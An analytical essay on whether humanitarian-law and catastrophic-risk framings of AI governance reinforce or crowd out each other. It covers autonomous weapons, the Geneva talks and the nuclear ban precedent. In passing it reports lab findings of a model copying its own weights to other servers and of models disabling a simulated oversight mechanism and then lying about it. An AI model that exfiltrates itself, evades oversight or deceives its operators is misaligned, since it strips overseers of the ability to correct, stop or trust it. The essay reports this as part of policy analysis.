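# Humanitarian law and catastrophic risk in AI governance: allies or rivals?

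## What the two framings are and how to tell alliance from crowding out

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, standards and company policies meant to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Much of the argument about it is about which harm to start from. Humanitarian organisations, disarmament campaigners and international lawyers mostly start from civilians who die in war and who is legally responsible for their deaths. Many AI researchers and the organisations around them start from the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI systems, harming whole societies. Both groups want governments to act and say that humans must stay in control. It is much less clear whether they help each other, ignore each other, or take attention, money and treaty text from each other.

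Two events show how different the two framings' starting points are. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the drone ran on an experimental AI system and was heading for propane tanks when it hit a wall. Its operators had first directed it towards a specific place, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. All three accounts rest on the same New York Times reporting.

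The other event took place in a laboratory and hurt nobody. Researchers gave a language model access to what they presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). When it had the opportunity, the model copied them to new servers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the result because a system that could do this reliably outside a laboratory might survive its operators' attempts to shut it down.

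Three people died in Zaporizhzhia, and the operators may have had as much control over the drone as they wanted, whereas in the laboratory only control over the machine was at stake.

### The law behind the humanitarian framing

In the humanitarian-law framing, the danger of AI is unlawful or unaccountable harm to people, mainly civilians in armed conflict, and the remedy is legal duties and prohibitions. The framing rests on international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to a conflict may fight and protects people who are not fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting IHL, interprets this law in detail for autonomous weapons in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

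The principle of distinction obliges parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object becomes a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature. A petrol station qualifies only in some circumstances, such as while enemy forces are using it, and may stop qualifying an hour later. Soldiers can also gain protection within seconds, by surrendering or falling wounded.

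The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Because the attack is judged by what the attacker should have expected when deciding to launch it, civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a breach, and an attack can be unlawful even if every civilian survives.

Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, where "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. They have to verify the target, choose the means that spare civilians most, give warning where they can, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. In the ICRC's view, this duty may sometimes require a commander to use a weapon that leaves a human time to intervene instead of an autonomous one.

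Two further rules apply before and after the fighting. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, must review each new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that if a weapon's software keeps learning, the weapon needs a new review whenever the learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which a drone cannot do.

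Autonomy makes all of this harder because the user has to make the legal judgement earlier. The person who activates the weapon does not know what will trigger it, or exactly where and when. The ICRC treats every strike as an attack that begins at activation, so the user must be satisfied at that point that any strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it runs, would be lawful. A crew can plausibly do that for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, but it is close to impossible in a city. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would also tightly limit all other autonomous weapons, including by allowing their use only where no civilians are present.

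Some lawyers doubt that the existing rules extend this far. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that international law governs human decisions and therefore does not cover killings in which software picks the target. The ICRC's position is, in effect, that the existing rules already apply whatever the technology, but that states disagree about what they require. Both positions lead to a call for new rules, which would fill a hole in the law if Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right and mainly supply agreed detail if the ICRC is right.

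### Weapons, advice and the missing defendant

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without a further human decision. It need not contain any AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as a crude example. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen. States have worked on a similar description in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft elements of an instrument that an expert group in Geneva revised over several rounds. The December 2025 version covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. The Zaporizhzhia drone was therefore an autonomous weapon if its operators gave it only a place to search, but closer to a guided missile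 if they had picked out the propane tanks themselves.

In a decision-support system, software proposes or ranks targets and a person formally decides. The ICRC's paper leaves these systems out, but the distinction between proposing and deciding can be small in practice because a person may approve whatever appears on the screen, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help. Participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. Labelling data is very different from choosing targets, so the experiment supports the concern about military use only by analogy.

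Campaigners usually respond to both kinds of system by demanding meaningful human control, which means that people understand and influence each use of force enough to answer for it. The British organisation Article 36 did much to bring the phrase into the debate. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, divides the idea into components: operators must understand how the system works; the technology must be predictable and reliable, and must let the operator intervene; and commanders must limit the area, the time and the types of target.

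Campaigners fear that without such control there will be an accountability gap, in which harm is done and no person can be held legally responsible. Human Rights Watch argues that prosecutors would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable act of a machine the operator could not understand, and that victims who sued the programmers would meet obstacles in civil law. The GGE on LAWS responded by declaring that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. That principle seems right, and the draft adds duties to investigate incidents and to keep a human chain of command. But a criminal court needs a particular defendant with a particular state of mind, and a general statement that humans are responsible does not identify one.

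### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

In the catastrophic-risk framing, the danger of AI is possible harm on a very large scale, including human extinction, and the response is to limit the development and release of advanced systems. Some of these harms would come from deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The harm most particular to this framing is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

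On their account, three conditions must be met. The system must have the capabilities to undermine control, such as hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown. It must also have a propensity to use them, either because someone instructs it to or because training left it "misaligned", with goals that conflict with what its developers or users intended. And people must deploy it where it has enough access to do damage. Researchers have seen partial signs of the first two in laboratory tests. When they told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", for instance, some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

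Experts disagree sharply about where this leads. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree because they forecast differently what systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them, and no existing data settle those questions. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough for loss of control to occur. They also reported that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements go out of date quickly.

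The two framings therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. A humanitarian lawyer can point to an identifiable attack and its victims, and argue about facts and law. Someone worried about catastrophe has to persuade governments to act before one happens, using experiments, trends and reasoning about what could happen.

### One phrase, two things to control

This difference is easy to miss because the two framings share vocabulary. The ICRC warns of a "loss of human control over the use of force", and Bengio and colleagues write of "loss of control" over general-purpose AI systems. The ICRC means that people must control what each strike hits, where, when and with what effect, whereas Bengio and colleagues mean that people must control the AI system itself, whatever it is doing.

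Either kind of control can fail while the other holds. A landmine gives nobody control over the particular explosion, but no one worries that it will escape or resist being dug up. A model that copies itself to another server has escaped its operators' control without using force against anyone. An obedient targeting program satisfies people who worry only about obedience, even if a commander uses it to commit the war crime of deliberately killing civilians.

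Some weapons would trouble both camps. If a weapon's software goes on learning after activation, its user may be unable to foresee what it will strike, and the ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature. An AI safety researcher would object to the same weapon because its behaviour can drift from what its operators intended. Two measures in the Geneva draft elements, in the version that the GGE on LAWS circulated in December 2025, address both concerns. States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time. Both measures were still in the draft in September 2026, when its supporters praised them in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The draft's limits on target types, duration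 and number of engagements concern only the strike.

Decision-support systems also bring the two framings together. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the active loss of control described above from a passive kind, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that they gradually lose control. A targeting officer who approves every suggestion without reading it is a small example of the passive kind. Bengio and colleagues leave this kind out of their assessment of loss of control, however, and discuss some of it under human autonomy.

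Governments that accept the word "control" still dispute its legal weight. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Türkiye joined the Geneva consensus in September 2026 on the understanding that references to control and human judgement create no new standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase. How often two documents use the phrase "human control" is therefore a poor guide to whether they agree.

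### Four questions for comparing texts

Political scientists and communication scholars have a vocabulary for this. In a definition from 1993 that later researchers lean on heavily, Robert Entman described framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement and a remedy. Adapted to legal and policy texts, the idea yields four questions, to which the framings in their pure form give these answers:

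| Question | Humanitarian-law framing | Catastrophic-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| What harm do the authors name? | Unlawful or unaccountable injury and death, chiefly of civilians in war | Harm to whole societies, up to human extinction |
| Who must answer for it? | States, commanders and operators | Chiefly the developers of advanced systems, and the governments that oversee them |
| When does the rule apply? | From a weapon's design and review through to each strike | During development, at release and while the system runs |
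| What remedy do they propose? | Prohibitions, limits on use, human control over force | Limits on development and release, safety tests, the means to stop a system |

Real documents don't fit the two framings neatly. The ICRC lists escalation of conflict among its concerns about autonomous weapons, and escalation can lead to harm on a very large scale. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also covers policing in peacetime, and observes that states have looked at the subject mainly through IHL because they have discussed it in a forum devoted to conventional weapons. Bengio and colleagues deliberately recommend no policy, which leaves the question about remedy unanswered. The questions therefore work better on a passage than on an organisation.

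Agreement on all four would still not amount to an alliance. The concept of an advocacy coalition, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier developed in the 1980s and later refined with Hank Jenkins-Smith, helps explain why. Such a coalition consists of people from many organisations who share basic policy beliefs and coordinate over a long period. Two groups can hold the same beliefs without ever speaking, while groups with different beliefs can work together for a time on a shared goal, such as a ban on one kind of weapon.

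### Where states take up the subject

At the United Nations, three bodies matter most. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty whose member states meet in Geneva to restrict particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so one country can block what all the others accept, as Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) explains. CCW members agreed in 2013 to start expert discussions on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The expert group behind the rolling text adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told states in a session that the United Nations transcribed. The group had no power to conclude a treaty, and the decision on whether to open negotiations belonged to the CCW's Review Conference that November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition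 for a treaty, called the conference an "inflection point".

The First Committee of the General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security. Every UN member has a vote on it, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The Security Council has fifteen members and is responsible for international peace and security. It can impose binding obligations on every state, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

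### Four relations and the traces they leave

The two framings could be related in any of four ways, and the relation may differ by resource. For example, two groups might sign the same letter but compete for the same grant.

An alliance is joint action that leaves a record, such as letters with signatories from both sides, overlapping membership lists, shared funds or jointly proposed treaty language. A single joint letter is weak evidence, since signing takes little effort. Money and staff time are stronger evidence of commitment, and so is a group's willingness to press a demand that matters mainly to its partner.

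When advocates of the two framings work in parallel, they hold separate meetings, have separate members and rarely cite each other's documents. People can easily mistake this for hostility, especially if they are advocates who feel ignored. Open opposition is easier to recognise because people publish attacks on the other framing, lobby against its proposals or ask officials to drop its subject. The positions that organisations take should count for more than quarrels between individuals on social media.

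Crowding out is the hardest to establish. One framing crowds out the other when it gains attention, money, agenda time or text that the other would otherwise have had, and this could happen in either direction. Let *A* be what the humanitarian framing actually received, and *A\** what it would have received without the catastrophic-risk framing. The amount crowded out is *A\** − *A*, and a negative difference means the newer framing helped the humanitarian one. This difference can't be measured directly because only *A* is observable.

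Published coverage alone can't show whether attention to extinction crowded out attention to autonomous weapons or added to it. Suppose a newspaper printed 40 articles on autonomous weapons in one year and 50 in the next, while its articles on AI and extinction rose from 10 to 60. If the editors would have printed 70 articles on weapons in the second year without the extinction story, that story displaced 20 articles even though coverage grew. But if excitement about extinction persuaded the editors to hire reporters who also wrote about weapons, and they would otherwise have printed only 30, it added 20.

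Crowding out also requires a scarce resource. Meeting time in Geneva is scarce. The CCW's expert group had ten days in all of 2026, according to the calendar of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), and delegates can't spend the same hour on two subjects. Philanthropic money is less fixed, since a donor who gives to prevent extinction might otherwise have given to malaria research, or to nothing.

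Researchers can estimate the missing quantity in a few ways. They can randomly assign people to read about one danger and measure their concern about the other, which gives a credible *A\** for readers but not for foreign ministries. They can compare newspapers, funders or forums that the catastrophic-risk framing reached early with similar ones that it reached late, if similar ones exist. Sometimes documents show the substitution directly, such as a funder's memo that moves a budget line from one cause to the other, or successive drafts in which a paragraph on extinction replaces one on civilians. Such records are rare, and the people who write them often have reasons to describe their choices favorably.

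## The arguments that the framings compete, and the replies

Years before ChatGPT, critics argued that the catastrophic-risk framing crowded out other concerns. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called the focus on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task) "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". This criticism spread in 2023, after many prominent figures in AI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

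*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in *Nature*, made the same charge that year. It argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine pushes countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that this portrayal lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial warned that an arms race in military AI had already begun and was making catastrophic conflict more likely, so it did not object to discussing catastrophe as such. Many humanitarian organisations would agree with that warning.

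### The distraction argument, premise by premise

People usually make the charge in interviews and opinion pieces, which leave most of the steps out. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, supplied them. By existential risk they mean mainly the risk of human extinction, and their reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
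   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - it lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves;
   - it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
   - it leads politicians to aim legislation at possible future developments.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
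3. So it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the pattern exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the researchers found no evidence that fear of extinction drove the growth. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. That is plausible, but fear may still have had a smaller effect on investment, since a company that warns its product may become uncontrollable is also telling investors that the product is powerful.

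AI executives are prominent, but academics, politicians and people from civil society, who don't share the executives' financial interests, also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates in their own industries while playing down the risks, so wealth and access may be enough to explain the prominence of AI executives. This comparison seems to me the best of the four rebuttals, because it shows that executives can dominate a debate without warning of catastrophe.

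There is less evidence on how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues cite two episodes. Google's chief executive called the biased output of the company's image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, and OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. They infer that companies attend to present embarrassments and would rather restrict all discussion of harm. But a company can both apologise for a bad product and warn of superintelligence, and two episodes are too few to show how often companies do either.

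Those who reply that the framings don't compete point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. International AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. So if extinction did dominate the summits, it did so only briefly. It is unclear whether this shift helped efforts to address present harms. President Trump had revoked Biden's order the month before the Paris summit, and attention that moves away from extinction may go to economic competition instead of to people whom AI has harmed.

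Premise 2 holds only if attention and resources are fixed. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they are, and cite an earlier analysis in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction rose. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because interest in AI ethics might have grown more without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also concede some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data helps with a present harm but may do nothing to prevent extinction.

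The paper fairly concludes that the argument is "largely unsupported", but that doesn't mean the argument is false. Every effect listed in premise 1 is a causal claim, and so is premise 2, although it looks like a point of logic. Philosophical analysis can expose a hidden assumption or offer a rival explanation, but it can't measure how much investment or legislation there would have been if nobody had talked about extinction. Survey experiments can test one small part of the causal chain by checking whether people who read about extinction then care less about present harms. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk from AI.

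The argument is also hard to apply to war. The neglected harms in the usual version are misinformation, biased algorithms and lost privacy. Even Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, gave examples of this kind. The mechanisms don't transfer neatly either. Technology executives may dominate a summit on AI safety, but foreign ministries and armed forces conduct the weapons talks in Geneva. Nature's complaint about racing transfers best, because governments that expect AI to determine who holds power have a reason to resist limits on its military use.

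### Harm that is hard to see

The critics have better arguments than the popular version of their case. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers document and the risks that leading governments discuss. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose systems on which companies build products such as ChatGPT. The paper reviews 167 papers on the risks and harms of these models, dated from 2018 to October 2023, and sorts the concerns into 14 categories. By contrast, it argues, Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI gave priority to speculative catastrophes and narrow technical ideas of safety. Civil-society groups also criticised the Bletchley summit in an open letter at the time.

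Critics who say catastrophic risk gets too much attention also explain why some other harms stay hidden. The electricity that a model consumes is fairly easy to measure, but unfair conditions for the workers who label its training data, or damage from the mines that supply its hardware, may come to light only years later, if at all. The people affected are often not represented where governments make the rules. An hour of official attention may therefore do more good if given to their problems than to a danger that famous scientists already describe on television.

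Still, the study measures only one side of the gap. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues searched academic papers and, as they acknowledge, left non-academic sources to later research, so they have no matching count of what the summits discussed. The gap also doesn't show that talk of extinction displaced other concerns. The researchers attribute the gap to power, private interests and geopolitical priorities. If those are the causes, governments might go on neglecting the same people even if everyone stopped talking about extinction.

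A blunter criticism is that the feared events have had plenty of time to happen and haven't. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes this case, arguing that after 60 years without recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly makes itself more capable) or strategic misalignment, people should revise their belief in near-term catastrophe downwards. The reasoning is Bayesian, which means that it adjusts a prior belief in proportion to the evidence:

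new odds = old odds × P(nothing seen | danger real) ÷ P(nothing seen | danger not real)

How far a lack of warning signs should lower belief in the danger depends on how likely a dangerous technology was to have shown some by now. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief in the danger and is sure that a harmless technology would have shown no warning signs. If a dangerous one had a 20% chance of showing none, the belief should drop to about 2%. If that chance was 95%, because the early systems were far too weak to misbehave strategically, the belief should drop only to about 9.5%. Most of those 60 years therefore provide little evidence. The premise also weakened two months later, when Bengio and colleagues reported that some models had disabled a simulated oversight mechanism in laboratory tests.

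Humanitarian advocates should be careful about dismissing catastrophic risks as speculative, because the same criticism would have counted against them. When states agreed in 2013 to hold expert talks on autonomous weapons, campaigners were warning mostly about weapons that did not yet exist. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely in battle. Acting before there are victims is a respectable humanitarian tradition, though opponents of pre-emptive bans tend to call it speculative.

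### When one concern outweighs every other

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that investigates the social effects of automated decisions, makes a more philosophical objection in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The organisation accepts that long-term risks deserve attention and that work on present accountability and on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but argues that this "breaks down" when people treat extinction as categorically more important than harm today.

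They mainly criticize the combination of longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, and expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Counting a trillion people who might live later adds another 100 million. A weapons treaty that spared 1,000 civilians a year for a century would save 100,000 lives, fewer than the project saves on either count. Nobody knows how to estimate the "one in 10,000", but if future people count, the project would still come out ahead with a far smaller probability.

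Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities come from experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened, so their precision is false. They also argue that rights don't belong in the calculation at all, because a government may not violate one person's dignity, however large the benefit elsewhere. They conclude that the two perspectives are "structurally at odds" as long as one side keeps this method.

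I think they are right about a person who reasons strictly in this way, but it's unclear how many people who warn about AI do. Someone who expects a disaster within 20 years can fear for their own children without any theory about trillions of future people. Even a strict longtermist would support work on present harms if it made extinction less likely, and Loi and colleagues give a reason to think it might. They suggest that human rights violations erode democracy, that eroded democracies fail to cooperate, and that countries can't deal with existential threats without cooperating. They say longtermists neglect this chain of effects because it is harder to model, but admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

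They also argue that the framing spreads through institutions. A fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation), placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the movement had access to an important office, but showing crowding out would also require evidence that the office dropped a topic or an official's account that the fellow changed the agenda.

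### The case for working on both

The usual reply is that governments can worry about two things at once. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, gave this reply to the *Nature* editorial, comparing the opposite view to believing that one must stop walking to chew gum. On its own, the reply is inadequate because ministries have limited staff and diplomats have limited time. Better replies explain why work on one problem might help with the other.

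One such reason is path dependence, the tendency of early choices to narrow later ones. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that the research directions, policies and collaborations people establish for today's problems could greatly affect the long term. They also argue that people working on immediate issues could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who look further ahead. States that agree today on how to investigate an autonomous strike would give later governments inspectors and shared technical standards to build on. But they might also settle on a definition that fits only drones, and path dependence would make that definition harder to change.

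Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people who want to set catastrophic AI risk aside have far more to prove than people who want to examine it, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about cold weather. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, whereas engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. For AI that threatens the whole species, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which is about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

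The obvious objection is that anyone could then demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny and come from leading researchers. Another objection is that such numbers are subjective. The reply is that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that risk managers always have to work with rough estimates.

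This argument succeeds against the view that governments should stop discussing extinction, but it doesn't establish how much they should spend on the risk. A danger can merit serious study and still deserve a smaller share of next year's budget than a problem that money would reliably reduce. Brookings, for example, urges policymakers to understand the existential threat but to spend most of their time, for now, on more urgent risks. Price accepts that resources are finite and recommends a joined-up approach to avoid inefficient specialisation.

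Human rights scholars have put both kinds of danger on one agenda. Risse's 2019 article in Human Rights Quarterly, *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, starts with discriminatory algorithms and other technology that touches almost every right in the Universal Declaration. It then turns to changes in work, which could call into question many people's status as participants in society. It ends with the prospect of living alongside machines that are intellectually and perhaps morally superior to people, which Risse calls highly speculative. A critic could fairly say that such speculation takes up space needed for victims of discrimination. But Risse orders the challenges by how soon they arise, so the article is a poor example of concern about extinction displacing concern about rights.

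### Present harms that add up

If today's harms are a route to catastrophe, the two sides are partly arguing about the same thing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) develop this idea in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, without assuming that anyone will build human-level AI. They borrow the concept of an existential risk factor, something that may not itself destroy humanity but makes another disaster more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The standard example is war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

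One of the pathways to catastrophe that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe involves armed conflict, the subject of humanitarian law. Countries that see themselves in an AI arms race may cooperate less, skimp on safety and invest in autonomous weapons. That raises the chance of armed conflict, which in turn raises the chance of nuclear use. On this account, a limit on autonomous weapons would protect civilians and also slightly reduce the risk of a much larger war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer the pathways as a hypothesis and attach no probabilities to them.

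Other versions concern peacetime. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes a scenario in which biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies combine to lock in inequality far more extreme than today's. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

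These accounts make an alliance reasonable, but one side's support is more conditional than the other's. For someone who cares mainly about extinction, a civilian's death in an autonomous strike matters partly because of what it might lead to. If better evidence showed that drones don't raise the risk of nuclear war, that person would have less reason to support a weapons treaty, while a humanitarian lawyer would have as much reason as before. The two can sign the same letter, but they may disagree when negotiators have to decide which clause to give up.

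The two framings may also share an opponent. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity; one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which starts from marginalised communities; and a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to accelerate and regards regulation as an obstacle. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each story presents the future as more fixed than it is, and so narrows the policies that people consider. The study covers only one text per camp, so it can't show how much any of them influenced a law, but it shows that the first two organisations want governments to restrain AI and Andreessen doesn't. If regulation of present harms stalls, opposition like his is a possible cause, as is talk of extinction.

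### Systems that nobody commands

So far the worry has been that attention to catastrophe harms the humanitarian cause. The reverse worry is that people who concentrate on law already in force will have nothing to offer when no commander or developer controls the system.

The law of war applies to parties to an armed conflict, and it requires an attack that someone plans or launches. A model that copies itself to outside servers in peacetime attacks nobody in the legal sense. The duty to review new weapons doesn't apply either, because a company that trains a general model to write software hasn't made a weapon, so no military lawyer examines the model. Criminal trials come after the harm. They may deter a reckless officer but not software, and after a disaster on the scale of a whole society there might be no working court.

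One response, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, is that every such disaster would involve human carelessness somewhere, so the familiar methods of preventing carelessness are enough. They reply that unconnected groups of researchers could each act responsibly and still produce results that become dangerous when others combine them. If the failure to coordinate also counts as carelessness, then so does every technological accident, and the argument no longer gives any guidance. The example also poses a practical problem for lawyers because it repeats the accountability gap on a far larger scale, with an enormous harm for which no one person is clearly to blame.

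*Superintelligence, power and human rights*, a joint report by the Norwegian Board of Technology and Norway's national human rights institution, examines what would happen to human rights in a world shaped by superintelligence in 2030 if companies, states, global institutions or a mixture of actors controlled the technology. Human rights law suits that question because a right is a claim on somebody. If nobody controls the system, the claim has to be made earlier, against whoever is deciding to build it.

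Humanitarian rules could still help at that earlier stage. Some sceptics about extinction argue that a superintelligence could do mass harm only if people had already given it the means, so governments should refuse to build autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction. A treaty banning these weapons would put that advice into law. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such restrictions would work once a superintelligence existed, since it might persuade or deceive people into giving it what it lacked. Such a ban therefore looks useful against weaker systems and reckless governments, but it doesn't replace limits on what developers build.

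The reverse worry is unfair in one respect, because the ICRC and Human Rights Watch also want a new treaty. But that treaty would cover only weapons and the use of force. It would not apply to a model in a company's data centre, even if states ratified it faster or its clause on human control were stricter.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which campaigners argued about catastrophe in humanitarian terms and won a treaty. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned of human extinction in the 1950s, but for decades governments discussed the weapons mainly as a deterrent. Deterrence works by threatening a catastrophe, so describing that catastrophe in more frightening terms did not obviously weaken the case for the bomb.

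In 2010 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, urged diplomats in Geneva to consider human beings and the law of war, as well as military doctrine, when discussing nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion does to people. Relief organisations explained that they couldn't treat the burned and irradiated survivors of even one detonation in a city. Scientists presented models in which smoke from a regional nuclear war cools the climate, ruins harvests and causes famine on other continents. The humanitarian framing could therefore cover both medical care in a single city and global starvation.

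On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with one against and one abstaining. Its preamble cites humanitarian law's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and also warns that the consequences of nuclear weapons "pose grave implications for human survival". The same legal text therefore contains both the humanitarian-law and the catastrophic-risk framing.

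Parts of this story closely resemble the AI case. States that wanted a ban had spent years in disarmament forums where a few countries could block progress, so they went to the UN General Assembly, where majorities decide. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are considering the same move. Critics also made the distraction charge, but in the nuclear case they made it against the humanitarian framing, which was the newer one. The five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, stayed away from the first conference, in Oslo, and complained that it would divert discussion from practical steps towards disarmament.

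The comparison with the campaign against nuclear weapons fails for three reasons. First, that campaign could draw on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the testimony of survivors, and records from about 2,000 nuclear tests, but nobody can testify about a loss of control over AI that ended a society. Second, warheads have no civilian use and inspectors can count them, whereas the same AI model may help both a hospital and a hacker. Third, someone normally orders a nuclear attack, and the law of war can bind that person. A loss of control over AI may happen without anyone ordering it.

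More important for the question of rivalry, the two arguments against nuclear weapons led to the same remedy. Abolishing the weapons would prevent both a burned city and a global famine, so no one had to choose between them. In AI, the remedies differ. Requiring a person to approve each strike does little about a model escaping from a laboratory, and limiting the training of large models does little about a cheap drone with a simple target-recognition program. The nuclear case is a better guide where a single AI remedy addresses both concerns, such as requiring that humans make any decision to launch nuclear weapons.

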